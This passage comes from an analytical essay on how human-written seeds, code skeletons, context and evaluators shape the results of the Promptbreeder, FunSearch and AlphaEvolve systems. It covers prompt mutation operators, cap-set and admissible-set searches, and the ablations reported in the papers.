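Several entries look machine-written. Mutation-prompts 27 to 31 ask for a new "mutator prompt" instead of a new task-prompt, as they might if someone had asked a chatbot for mutator prompts and pasted in the replies. Number 31 then continues with the heading "Increase Specificity:", which seems to belong to a different list. If a model drafted these lines, they reflect its prior as well as a designer's, but they were still supplied to the search, not produced by it.

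Fernando and colleagues advise users to put as much domain knowledge as they can into both lists, which brings human priors directly into the search. They also show how a model could generate the lists. They give it the problem description with the request "List of 10 Diverse ideas helpful in solving tasks like this one:" and then repeat the request for each idea it returns, down to three levels. For GSM8K, the ideas include drawing a diagram and writing equations. The paper reports no scores for a search that uses these generated lists, so it's unclear whether they could replace the hand-designed ones.

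The paper contrasts Promptbreeder's single problem description with EvoPrompt's hand-designed starting prompts. This comparison is fair for the task-specific text, but Promptbreeder also starts from 95 general texts, many of which contain advice on solving problems.

### The operators and their success rates

The operators differ in what they show the model. The table gives the share of cases in which each one produced a task-prompt that scored higher than its parent on GSM8K.

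| Operator | What the model receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order hyper-mutation | The problem description and a random thinking style, from which it writes a new mutation-prompt | 42% |
| Lineage-based mutation | Earlier best prompts from the same line of descent, in chronological order | 26% |
| First-order hyper-mutation | The hyper-mutation prompt and the current mutation-prompt | 23% |
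| Ranked list | The population from worst to best, under a heading that gives the opposite order | 12.7% |
| Direct mutation | Either the mutation-prompt and a task-prompt, or the problem description and "A list of 100 hints:" | 12% |
| Unranked list | The population in random order, without scores | 10.7% |
| Lamarckian mutation | Correct worked answers, from which it infers the instruction | 6.3% |

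Both kinds of hyper-mutation then apply the new mutation-prompt to a task-prompt, so the program can score the result. With "A list of 100 hints:", the program keeps the first hint as the new task-prompt and ignores everything the search has found so far. The Lamarckian operator is named after the theory that organisms pass on traits acquired during life. Its fixed text attributes the worked answers to a friend who had received an instruction, and ends with "The instruction was:".

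Two other procedures don't call the model. Crossover replaces a task-prompt with one from another member in 10% of cases, and context shuffling changes the stored worked solutions. This makes ten procedures, but the paper counts nine, perhaps because crossover runs after another operator.

The most successful operator starts again from the description and the list of thinking styles, without using the mutation-prompts that the search has evolved. First-order hyper-mutation, which is meant to improve an existing mutation-prompt, succeeded about half as often. In this respect, returning to the designers' text seems to have worked better than building on the instructions the search had produced.

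But the percentages are hard to interpret. Suppose the two prompts in a tournament and the new prompt are equally good, and each is scored on a separate batch of questions. Each has the same chance of the highest score, so the new prompt beats the winner about one time in three. An operator that returned the winner unchanged would have a success rate of around 33%, which is higher than the rates in six of the table's seven rows. A high rate can mean that an operator makes useful changes or that it changes very little. The table also doesn't show how large the improvements were. Fernando and colleagues conclude from it that all the operators are important, but establishing that would require separate runs with each operator removed.

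The designers also tailored the operators' wording to their model. To develop the ranked list, they wrote a set of prompts by hand, gave them made-up scores, and sampled 100 new prompts for each way of presenting them. When each prompt had a numerical score next to it, reversing the scores made no difference to the output. Telling the model that the list ran from worst to best did make a difference, but the new prompts then resembled the end of the list too closely, so the designers used the false heading to correct this. They expect other language models to behave differently and recommend repeating such tests for each one.

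### Six "evolved" mutation-prompts

Fernando and colleagues list the most successful mutation-prompts from one GSM8K run. Each score is the share of uses that led to a better task-prompt. The last column gives the closest match among the designers' texts.

| Mutation-prompt in the run | Score | Closest text by the designers |
|---|---|---|
| "Please summarise and improve the following instruction" | 24.13% | The hyper-mutation prompt, apart from one letter and the colon |
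| "Simplify this instruction by breaking it up into separate sentences", with a request for simple wording | 17.8% | None |
| "As a really good teacher, explain the instruction", as if to a child | 16.2% | Mutation-prompt 8, with "are" in place of "were" |
| "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child" | 10.0% | Mutation-prompts 7 and 8, reworded |
| "100 hints" | 4.3% | "A list of 100 hints:", shortened |
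| "A list of 100 hints" | 3.4% | "A list of 100 hints:" |

Four of the six evolved mutation-prompts are copies or fragments of human-written strings, and another rewords two seeds. The best of the six is a copy of the hyper-mutation prompt (H). The most likely explanation is that the model, given H and a mutation-prompt (M) as one text, sometimes repeated H instead of following it, and the copy then became a mutation-prompt.

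The two "hints" rows may not have evolved. The paper calls "A list of 100 hints:" a mutation-prompt when it describes direct mutation, so these rows may just record uses of that operator. The teacher prompt could be a seed that survived the whole run, with a copying error. Only the prompt about separate sentences contains a substantially new request. It came second, which suggests that the model can write a useful mutation-prompt of its own.

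This comparison is an inference from the wording of six prompts from a single run. The paper doesn't print their ancestry, so a near-copy could have descended from a seed or arisen independently. It also doesn't report how many uses each score is based on. If a mutation-prompt had been used 29 times, seven successes would give 24% and five would give 17%, so the top three could easily be in the wrong order. A run uses about 301 million input tokens and takes about 12 hours, which may be why the analysis covers only one.

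### Where the winning task-prompts came from

For MultiArith, the first of the two winning task-prompts is the problem description followed by thinking style 38, "Let's think step by step." The other winning task-prompt joins three existing texts:

- the problem description again
- "Explain the problem to someone else as a way to simplify it", nearly identical to part of mutation-prompt 47
- "What is the core issue or problem that needs to be addressed?", which is thinking style 16 word for word

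The search selected and arranged these sentences but added almost no wording. Its prompts score 99.7%, compared with 99.3% for "Let's think step by step" alone, so a better arrangement could hardly have improved the score.

Both winning task-prompts for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, repeat a mistake in the problem description. The printed description is "Solve the multiple choice math word problem" followed by the answer letters. It is identical to the description for AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, and someone probably copied it by accident. One winner is this description unchanged. The other also mentions a "math word problem" and then suggests recalling similar problems, as mutation-prompt 43 does. The mistake probably survived because the model can tell from the question what kind of answer it needs, so deleting "math" would raise the score little or not at all. EvoPrompt's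 stray "math task" may have survived for the same reason.

Some task-prompts contain text that the designers wrote for the rewriting step. In a GSM8K run with GPT-3.5, both winning task-prompts call for answers "without using any words from the original instructions". Mutation-prompts 13 and 14 set that rule for rewriting an instruction, and it makes little sense as advice on arithmetic. A run with a later GPT-3.5 model produced a prompt about "taking breaks as needed", which resembles the advice in mutation-prompt 50 to take a short break. Despite the leftover seed text, the search had found something useful, since these prompts scored 65.5% and 63.9%, well above the 52.5% and 53% for "Let's think step by step" with the same models.

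The few-shot winners contain even more of it. In a task that asks for a word's first letter, one winning prompt is the heading of the ranked list, starting "A List of Responses in descending order of score". For AddSub, another arithmetic set, the winners are "The mutant" and "mutant", presumably from the label "INSTRUCTION MUTANT:". They still reached 100% and 89.3%. Fernando and colleagues explain that in the few-shot version the worked solutions largely determine the score, while the task-prompts often become nonsense. Selection doesn't act against harmless text, so finding a seed in a winning prompt doesn't show that the seed helped.

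Shared wording isn't always evidence that an evolved prompt came from a seed, either. Recalling a similar problem is common advice in mathematics teaching, and a model could suggest it without having seen mutation-prompt 43. Long exact matches, such as thinking style 16 and the list heading, are much harder to explain as coincidence. Removing a seed and repeating the search several times would show whether its phrase still appeared and whether the score changed.

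### Prompts that no seed contains

The winning prompt for GSM8K is the single word "SOLUTION", with a stray quotation mark and apparently nothing in the second slot. It scores 83.9%, compared with 80.2% for OPRO's "deep breath" prompt. Several seeds mention solutions, but none consists of this word alone. In the transcripts printed in the paper, the first task-prompt comes at the start of the answer. The model was untuned, like OPRO's scorer, so a heading that usually precedes a worked answer probably made the model likely to write one. If so, the prompt works because of the model's prior.

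For SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, one of the winning task-prompts is "visualise solve number". No seed contains that phrase, but its words may be left over from longer texts. Mutation-prompts 41 and 48 involve visualising a problem or its solution, and the problem description includes "solve" and "numeral". The other winning task-prompt combines part of the problem description with the fixed ending for answers.

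A clearer exception is a GSM8K prompt that begins "Show all your working" and continues with numbered rules about notation, full sentences and neat handwriting. It reads like the cover of a school exam paper, and the model's training data presumably included such papers. AddSub's second zero-shot prompt, "You know what's cool? A million dollars", has no visible connection to the seeds or to arithmetic.

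The sampling settings encourage such departures. The model generates new prompts at a temperature that starts between 1.0 and 2.0. Temperature controls how often unlikely tokens appear, and 2.0 is high enough to produce gibberish. When a search gets stuck, the designers can also put about 50 random characters in front of the request. People therefore set the amount of randomness as well as the starting text, but they didn't specify the prompts that would result.

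### What the search added to the initial prompts

The 2024 version of the paper includes two baselines that help separate the effect of the search from that of its seeds. One uses the problem description as both task-prompts. The other generates about 2,000 prompts from the seed lists by the usual initialisation method, without evolving them. This is similar to the number of candidates in a full run, which makes 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations. All figures are test accuracy in per cent with PaLM 2-L, without worked solutions.

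| Dataset | Description only | 2,000 initial prompts | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 84.0 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| SingleEq | 94.7 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| AddSub | 87.8 | 85.8 | 87.8 |
| SVAMP | 86.0 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| StrategyQA | 15.9 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.3 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
| AQuA-RAT | 59.4 | 57.9 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 60.1 | 65.5 | 83.9 |

On GSM8K the full search gained 18.4 points over the better baseline. On the other seven datasets it gained 1.2 points on average, and on AddSub it gained nothing. So on most datasets, either the description alone or a large sample from the seed lists did almost as well as evolution. Some scores were already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement, but the scores on StrategyQA and AQuA-RAT were not.

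The GSM8K result is strong evidence that variation and selection can find prompts that the initialisation misses. It agrees with the single-step test of OPRO, which also found little gain without feedback. The size of the difference is less certain because the paper doesn't explain how the prompt it tested was chosen from the 2,000 initial ones. If that prompt was the highest scorer on a single batch of 100 questions, luck probably raised its score.

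The paper's main text describes the "description only" baseline as a search that starts from the description, but the table's caption describes it as having the description in both slots. The caption fits the numbers better. The baseline scored 15.9% on StrategyQA, where every answer is yes or no, which suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form. Even a short search should have corrected that.

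### Removing one part at a time

Fernando and colleagues also replaced four parts of the system one at a time, in small runs with a population of 10 and 200 evaluations. The figures below are changes in the population's mean score over the whole run, in percentage points, so a negative number means the original part was helping.

| Change to the system | Average over eight datasets | GSM8K | Range over datasets |
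|---|---|---|---|
| Start every task-prompt as the plain description | −8.7 | −13.0 | −13.7 to −2.4 |
| Replace Lamarckian mutation with direct mutation | −3.6 | −4.7 | −8.1 to −0.3 |
| Replace hyper-mutation with direct mutation | −3.3 | −4.1 | −16.4 to +1.8 |
| Start every member with the same mutation-prompt | −1.5 | +4.8 | −12.1 to +4.8 |

Removing the step that generates the initial task-prompts from the seed lists hurt performance more than any other removal on seven of the eight datasets. Promptbreeder cites this as evidence that thinking styles contribute on their own. But the experiment removes the thinking styles and the initial use of mutation-prompts together, so it can't separate their effects.

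Averaging over the whole run also favours initialisation. A population that starts with better prompts has a higher mean from the first evaluation, and a run of only 200 evaluations gives the other population little time to catch up. This measure can show that the seed lists provide a head start, but not how much of it would remain after 2,000 evaluations with a population of 50.

The last row of the table replaces the random draw with a single mutation-prompt, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", which is also the hyper-mutation prompt. On GSM8K the population scored 4.8 points higher with this one sentence than with the list of 56. A near-copy of it was also the most successful mutation-prompt in the separate GSM8K run described earlier. The two results support each other, although both come from the same dataset. On three other datasets the single sentence did as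 well as the list or slightly better.

The averages for mutation-prompts depend heavily on StrategyQA. Without that dataset, drawing from the list makes no difference on average, and removing hyper-mutation lowers the average score by 1.5 points instead of 3.3. That is a modest benefit for the ability to rewrite mutation-prompts, which is Promptbreeder's main advance over EvoPrompt and OPRO. The benefit is also uncertain, because the paper doesn't report repeated runs or a measure of spread for these figures.

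Another experiment changed more of the human-written text at once, using 24 short language tasks, such as making nouns plural, from the work on Automatic Prompt Engineer, an earlier prompt optimiser. Fernando and colleagues gave Promptbreeder that system's method for making the initial prompts and its single mutation-prompt, an instruction to write a variation with the same meaning. Promptbreeder averaged 45.0% over the 24 tasks with the borrowed text, compared with 82.2% with its own text and worked solutions.

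That difference is too large to attribute to wording alone. The borrowed version scored 0% at listing the letters of a word, which suggests that its answers were in the wrong format. The paper doesn't make clear whether this version also included worked solutions, which could have corrected the format. Promptbreeder's two winning task-prompts for that task were each just a question mark, yet they reached 99%, so most of that score must have come from the worked solutions.

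### Changing the problem description

The description is the shortest human-written part of the set-up, and it had a large effect on GSM8K. In two runs of 2,500 evaluations each, Fernando and colleagues replaced the correct description with "Write some text" in one and "Write a poem" in the other.

| Problem description | Best prompts at the start | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| "Write some text" | 57.5% | 66.6% |
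| "Write a poem" | 33.8% | 57.7% |

With the correct description, the search reached 83.9%. The score was 26.2 points lower with one misleading sentence and 17.3 points lower with a neutral one. After evolution, the run that started from "Write some text" only matched "Let's think step by step", which scores 66.5% without any search.

The winning prompts show where the search got its material. One that evolved from "Write a poem" instructs the solver to "innovate with an exciting mutator prompt", in the style of mutation-prompts 27 to 31. From "Write some text", the best initial pair was "1st part" and "Trewe sit mtew", and the final pair was "frstpart" and "few it eomt". The initial gibberish scored 57.5%, close to the 60.1% for the correct description in both slots, probably because the fixed ending still specified that the answer should be a number.

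The prompt "SOLUTION" contains nothing from the correct description, and the model could have written it in the other two runs, but neither run found it or anything comparable. The correct description may have made good prompts easier to reach, even though it left no trace in the best one. Comparing the winning prompt with the seeds would miss that kind of influence. With only one reported run for each replacement description, however, some of the difference could be luck.

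A test on the ETHOS hate speech dataset suggests that worked answers can partly make up for a poor task description. The description "Determine whether a text contains hate speech" scores 80% when used as a prompt, and a search that started from it reached 89%. The two evolved prompts list criteria such as dehumanising language, the speaker's intent and satire. None of these criteria are in the seed lists, so they came from the model's training, though the phrase "The advice was:" resembles the Lamarckian operator's template.

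In the 2023 version of the paper, Fernando and colleagues also started the search from the description "Solve the Problem", which doesn't mention hate speech. The full system reached 81.6%, 7.4 points below its result with the proper description. Without the Lamarckian operator, it reached 64.6%. On GSM8K this operator had a low success rate and couldn't make up for bad descriptions, but here it seems to have supplied much of what the description left out. It could do so because human labels on the texts determined which worked answers counted as correct.

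## FunSearch: little instruction, a hand-built program skeleton

Promptbreeder's designers gave their search 95 general texts about solving problems and rewriting instructions. FunSearch, which appeared a few months later, uses almost no such text, and its prompts consist almost entirely of code. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to look for Python functions that help solve open mathematical problems. They put much of what they knew about each problem into the skeleton, the fixed code around each function.

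### A prompt made of code

To request a new function, the search program draws two earlier ones, favouring high scores, and numbers them from worse to better. For the cap set problem, which the next part explains, the prompt contains:

1. The line "Finds large cap sets." and some import statements.
2. The lower-scoring function, renamed `priority_v0`, with a sentence explaining that it returns the priority for adding a vector to the cap set.
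3. The higher-scoring function, renamed `priority_v1`.
4. The header of a third function, `priority_v2`, with no body.

In the code released with the paper, the prompt ends like this:

```python
def priority_v2(element, n):
    """Improved version of `priority_v1`."""
```

The model continues the text by writing the function body. The prompt has about 25 words of English, plus any comments in the two earlier functions. "Improved version of" is a mutation instruction, but it doesn't specify what to change or how. The numbering serves a similar purpose to OPRO's sorted list, though FunSearch leaves out the scores.

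The prompt mentions cap sets twice but doesn't define them, and it omits the code that uses the priorities and the code that scores the result. Davis argues in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that the model is never told what problem it is working on. This is slightly overstated, because the model may have met the term "cap set" in training. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also believe that the model uses little context about the problem, but they report no test with the two mentions deleted.

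Later users of FunSearch have sometimes put more instruction in the prompt. In *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026), the prompt also describes the construction task. People still provide a fixed solver, validity check and evaluator, and the model writes only the priority function.

### Cap sets and the code that builds them

A cap set is a collection of vectors that contains no line. Each vector is a list of n numbers chosen from 0, 1 and 2. Three different vectors form a line if in every position their entries are either all equal or all different. For example, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four of the nine vectors, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions.

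The skeleton builds a cap set as follows:

1. It lists all 3ⁿ vectors, which is 6,561 in eight dimensions.
2. It calls the priority function on each vector and gets one number back.
3. It goes through the vectors from the highest number to the lowest, and adds each one unless it would complete a line with two vectors already in the set.

The evaluator's score is the size of the finished set. The search changes only the priority function, which initially returns 0 for every vector.

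Even with this empty seed, the skeleton builds a fairly large cap set. All the vectors tie, so the code takes them in dictionary order. It rejects any vector that contains a 2, because that vector completes a line with two earlier ones, one with 0s in place of its 2s and the other with 1s. The code keeps every vector made of only 0s and 1s, which in eight dimensions gives 2⁸ = 256 vectors.

The previous record in eight dimensions was 496, from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets. FunSearch found a priority function that yields 512, but only 4 of 140 runs found a set of that size, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. In dimensions three to seven, FunSearch only matched the best known sizes.

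### What a fixed priority cannot express

The skeleton computes every priority before it adds the first vector, so a priority can't depend on which vectors are already in the set. This excludes rules such as "next, add the vector that rules out the fewest others". In two dimensions, if the set contains only (0,0), adding (1,1) rules out one more vector, (2,2). If the set contains (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), then (2,2) is already ruled out, and adding (1,1) rules out two more, (1,2) and (2,1). The rule would have to give (1,1) a different priority in each case, but the priority function gives each vector only one. A program inside this skeleton also can't remove a vector that it added too early.

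These limits restrict how the skeleton builds cap sets but not which ones it can produce. For any cap set, a function could return 1 for its members and 0 for all other vectors, and the skeleton would then include the whole set. But if the set has no pattern, the function has to list the members one by one, and a model is very unlikely to write such a list correctly. The skeleton therefore acts as a human prior that favours cap sets a short scoring rule can describe.

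Davis was surprised that the team chose the simplest possible greedy algorithm. He suggests scoring whole sets instead of single vectors, or using a search that can swap members in and out. He thinks a more sophisticated skeleton with a simpler priority function might do better. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), a later study of FunSearch, notes that there are many other ways to set up the fixed part. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried programs that made more sophisticated use of the current set, but got no better results. They give no figures for those attempts, so it's hard to tell how thorough the attempts were.

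### Reading a program and restricting the next search

The set of 512 vectors was a record for eight dimensions. Mathematicians are more interested in the capacity C, roughly the factor by which the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, C is the least upper bound of cₙ^(1/n) over all n. The 512-vector set shows only that C is at least 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181, and mathematicians had already proved a lower bound of 2.2180. The best upper bound is 2.756.

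To improve the lower bound, the researchers searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. Like a cap set, an admissible set consists of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s, but it follows different rules, and all its vectors have the same number of non-zero entries. An I(12,7) is an admissible set of the largest possible size whose vectors have 12 entries, 7 of them non-zero. With another greedy skeleton and another seed that returned 0, FunSearch found an I(12,7), which raised the bound to 2.2184.

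To make the winning function easier to understand, the researchers ran the search again with a score that slightly penalised giving high priority to vectors that didn't end up in the set. They noticed that the resulting function always handled positions 0, 4 and 8 together, and likewise three other groups of three. Rotating the entries within a group left the priority unchanged. They then found the same symmetry in the admissible set itself, where rotating the entries within any group turned each member into another member or left it as it was.

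They guessed that larger symmetric sets might exist, and rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric ones. It now represents each group of three entries with one of seven symbols, and the code adds all the rotations. For vectors with 24 entries, this reduces the combinations to list from 3²⁴, about 282 billion, to 7⁸, about 5.8 million. Searches with the new skeleton produced the larger sets in the lower half of this table.

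| Admissible set | Skeleton | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|---|
| I(11,7), the earlier record | None (found by a conventional solver) | 2.2180 |
| I(12,7) | General | 2.2184 |
| I(15,10) | Symmetric sets only | 2.2194 |
| 237,984 vectors with 24 entries | Symmetric sets only | 2.2202 |

About four-fifths of the improvement, 0.0018 out of 0.0022, came after people had restricted the search. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also links the record directly to the smaller search space. *X-evolve* (2025), a later system, kept the restriction and raised the bound to 2.2203 with a symmetric admissible set of 1,270,863 vectors.

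Unlike the original cap set skeleton, this one rules out some results entirely, because no priority function can make it build an asymmetric set. Fewer than 1% of the possible I(12,7) sets are symmetric, so the researchers excluded nearly all the solutions of that size to be able to search much larger sizes.

Davis attributes the observation to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the team who had helped to prove the upper bound of 2.756, and gives him 99.99% of the credit for this step. But three of five runs had already found an I(12,7), and all three sets were symmetric, although no one had asked for symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues offer two explanations: symmetric sets need less code to describe, and the model tends to write code that resembles human code. The preference for short code also comes partly from humans, since the designers made FunSearch favour shorter programs when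 it chooses examples for the prompt. The step needed both Ellenberg's insight and a readable program that contained the symmetry.

### Tests of the skeleton

The supplement reports ablations on finding an I(15,10), which has 3,003 vectors. Each version had five runs.

| Change to FunSearch | Runs that found all 3,003 vectors |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| One earlier function in the prompt instead of two | 1 |
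| One population instead of ten separate ones | 0 |
| The initial prompt every time, with no evolved functions | 0 |
| An ordered list of vectors instead of a priority function | 0 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Google's Codey | 0 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 |

Five runs are too few to rank the versions by successes alone. If two of ten runs succeed, both will fall in a given group of five about 22% of the time by chance. The average size of the sets is more informative, and from it the researchers conclude that the skeleton and the evolution of prompts are particularly important. The result for evolution agrees with the tests of OPRO and Promptbreeder without feedback.

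The researchers call the version with an ordered list "without skeleton", but it keeps most of the human-written code. The model writes a program that orders the vectors, and fixed code then goes through them and builds a symmetric set as before. The test therefore compares two ways of expressing an order. It doesn't compare the greedy method with another method, or with a program the model writes from scratch. The researchers claim more broadly that a skeleton helps because the model doesn't have to recreate known code and risk breaking it. That is plausible, but this ablation tests only a small part of it.

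Comparing the general and symmetric skeletons gives clearer evidence. FunSearch found full-size sets up to I(12,7) with the general skeleton, and both I(12,7) and I(15,10) with the symmetric one. A conventional solver also benefited from human restrictions, reaching only I(9,5) without them and I(11,7) with constraints a mathematician designed by hand. Even with the general skeleton, FunSearch got further than the constrained solver, so the search contributed something that the hand-designed constraints didn't.

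The random edits show how far the human-written parts can go without a language model. The researchers designed these edits by hand and tuned them using what they knew of FunSearch's best programs. The results were better than they had expected, and they took this as a sign that the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure are powerful. But after more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 vectors of the full set. According to figures that Davis obtained from the team, FunSearch's best run started 1,161 vectors short with the empty seed. It was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, and it completed the set after about 1.7 million.

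### Human knowledge in code, and the function nobody supplied

FunSearch shows why the length of the instructions is a poor measure of the human contribution. Its designers cut the mutation instruction to three words, but they also decided that a candidate should be a scoring rule, that a greedy procedure should use it, and that exact code should reject every invalid vector. The model can't ignore this skeleton as it can ignore advice in a Promptbreeder seed, because the skeleton runs whatever the model writes. Removing most of the mutation instructions therefore moved the human prior into code, where its effect is more dependable.

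Seed programs can also contain human knowledge. In bin packing, a program must put items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. FunSearch started from "best fit", a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, so the search didn't have to discover that rule. On simulated sets of 5,000 items, best fit used 3.98% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.68% more.

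In FunSearch's defense, people did not supply the decisive function for cap sets. The function used to build the set of 512 vectors checks whether certain entries match their mirror images, counting from the two ends of the vector, and treats vectors without zeros separately. The skeleton and the prompt mention neither idea, and the seed contains no ideas at all. The researchers understood the pattern only afterwards, by studying the program and its output, and then wrote a direct construction of the set by hand.

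This reply is right about the function. The skeleton alone yields 256 vectors, far below the old record of 496, and 136 of 140 runs with the same skeleton failed to reach 512. People had reduced an open problem to one short function, but they didn't know what that function should be. The symmetry result is more mixed. The later priority functions were also new, but people had built the most useful known regularity into the code before the search began. AlphaEvolve lets the model edit much larger parts of a program, so less of the solution has to be in fixed code.

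## AlphaEvolve: expert context, problem set-up and prompts the model writes for itself

AlphaEvolve came out in May 2025 as the successor to FunSearch. It can change hundreds of lines of code, compared with ten or twenty for FunSearch. Its prompts are also longer and can include equations, advice and whole research papers, so people have more room to tell the model what to try. The model can also write some of the instructions in its own prompts, much as in Promptbreeder.

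### What the user supplies

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper that introduced the system, divide the work between a person who defines "what" and a search that works out "how". The person supplies:

1. An initial program that runs, with comments marking the start and end of each block that the search may change.
2. The code outside those blocks, which is the skeleton and stays fixed.
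3. An evaluator, in the form of a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
4. Optional written context, such as instructions, equations, code snippets or papers.

The initial program can be almost empty, with functions that only return a constant, or it can already be very good. The search for a rule to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres started from the one Google was using at the time.

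The user also decides part of the "how" by choosing what a candidate program does. The program can write out a mathematical object directly, build it by a rule, or search for it within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect that building rules suit problems with symmetrical solutions and that search programs suit the others. Choosing a format therefore means guessing what the answer looks like before the model has written anything.

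The white paper treats the written context as optional, but later papers describe it as a normal part of the set-up. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) presents a related system that learns during the search, and requires a text that describes the problem and outlines possible ways to improve known bounds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to encryption code for Google's chips, and describes a workflow that starts with a programmer's "expert-guided, task specific instructions".

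### How the program assembles a request

For each request, a component called the prompt sampler draws a parent program and some other programs from the database of scored candidates. The white paper prints a shortened example for improving an image classifier. Its parts come in this order:

1. A role and a general task: the model should act as an expert software developer and improve the code step by step.
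2. Earlier programs that did well, each with its scores.
3. The current program, with its scores.
4. Rules for writing a change as a pair of blocks, one with the code to find and one with its replacement, and a reminder to keep the changes consistent with each other.
5. A request for a new idea "inspired by your expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning".

In the example, the model replies that the network is too simple. It raises the number of blocks from three to six and changes the training algorithm. The program applies those edits to the parent and sends the result to the evaluator.

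AlphaEvolve's request for a new idea is nearly as general as FunSearch's "Improved version of", because it mentions two fields of expertise but doesn't specify a change to make. Users put specific advice in the written context.

Users can also vary the wording by putting placeholders in the template, writing several alternatives for each one, and setting each alternative's probability. Three placeholders with four alternatives each give 64 possible versions of the template, all written by people.

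Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, the service inserts the user's context into every generation prompt. The context therefore stays in the prompt for the whole run, whether or not it helps, while a seed program can disappear from the population once better programs replace it.

The context can also be very long. Google Cloud recommends keeping the problem description, code and earlier programs below 200,000 tokens in total, about the length of a long novel. It advises users to include known good approaches and explicit instructions about what not to do. The evaluator can also add text, such as an explanation of why a program failed, which the service appends to later prompts. People write the code that produces this feedback, so their knowledge reaches the model this way too. According to Google Cloud's *Logical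 flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the user is responsible for designing the evaluator, while the service supplies the models, the database and the prompt sampler.

### Instructions that the model writes

Novikov and colleagues use "meta prompt" for the instructions that the model writes, not for the whole request, and call this part of the system "meta prompt evolution". These instructions are closer to Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts.

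The white paper has only one sentence on the prompts the model writes for itself. In an extra step, the model suggests instructions and context for the main prompt. The system keeps them in a separate database and evolves them in a way "analogous to the solution programs". So the model writes part of its own prompt, and the search keeps some of what it writes for later use.

Novikov and colleagues do not explain how the system scores an instruction. By analogy with programs, an instruction probably gets credit when the programs written under it score well. If so, judging instructions takes many more samples than judging programs. Suppose one instruction leads to an improvement in 4% of requests and another in 2%. After 100 requests with each, the worse instruction will have produced at least as many improvements as the better one about a quarter of the time. AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands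 of samples in a run, so it can reliably compare only a limited number of instructions.

The white paper also doesn't list which parts of the template stay fixed. The rules for formatting a change almost certainly do, because the program has to parse the model's reply. Someone must also have written the request to the model for new instructions, which corresponds to Promptbreeder's hyper-mutation prompt. The white paper mentions no procedure for changing this request.

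Novikov and colleagues print neither that request nor any instruction that evolved from it, so readers can't compare the two as they can compare Promptbreeder's seed lists with its winning prompts. Readers therefore can't tell whether an evolved instruction contains a new idea about the problem or paraphrases the user's context.

The cloud service may use the same method. Google Cloud says that AlphaEvolve automatically varies its core instructions from one generation to the next to keep the model from falling into repetitive patterns, and that users don't need to configure this. The documentation doesn't specify whether the model or Google's engineers write the variants.

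### What the ablations measured

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve and tested it on two tasks: finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

| Version | What changed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | Every request contained the same initial program | Both |
| No context | The prompt contained no explicit problem-specific context | Both |
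| No meta-prompt evolution | The model did not write instructions for the prompt | Matrix multiplication |
| No full-file evolution | The search could change only one function, the loss function | Matrix multiplication |
| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture of small and large ones | Matrix multiplication |

The AlphaEvolve paper reports that every part brought a significant improvement, based on three runs of each version. It shows the results as curves of an aggregated score against the share of the computing budget used, without a table of final values. The curves can't be converted into a number of multiplications saved or spheres added, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size.

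The result for evolution agrees with the similar tests of OPRO, Promptbreeder and FunSearch.

The result for context is the white paper's most direct evidence that human-written text matters. But the paper doesn't reproduce the explicit context, and the researchers removed all of it at once, so we can't separate the effects of different kinds of help, such as an equation that defines the problem, a fact about the evaluator or a suggestion about method.

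Novikov and colleagues write that meta-prompt evolution could let the system surpass what a human prompter achieves, but their ablation compares model-written instructions with none, not with instructions that an expert keeps revising. Some of the benefit could also come from variety alone, since changing a prompt's wording may produce more varied programs even if the new wording is no better. Two more versions of the ablation would have helped to separate these effects: one that picks model-written instructions at random, and one that rotates through alternatives written by people.

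The version that could change only the loss function was closer to FunSearch, because human-written code determined everything else. It did worse, which suggests that the fixed code limited the search on this task.

### Human ideas in the matrix-multiplication search

The best-known result in the white paper is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. A method with R multiplications corresponds to writing a particular three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of R simple arrays. AlphaEvolve evolves a program to look for that sum, rather than looking for it directly. The program starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the sum is right.

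People supplied a description of the problem and a standard program of this kind. Fifteen successive mutations turned it into the winning program, which has many additions, including several kinds of random noise and new settings for the training algorithm.

One addition to the winning program, a penalty for numbers far from integers or half-integers, can be traced to a sentence the researchers wrote in the prompt. The evaluator rounds every number to the nearest integer or half-integer to make the method exact, and the sentence asked for solutions close to such numbers. The model itself wrote the code for the penalty and for increasing its weight over the course of a run.

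People also chose to use complex numbers. The printed changes show that the starting program already used them, and the 48-multiplication method depends on them, so the search didn't have to find the move from real to complex numbers.

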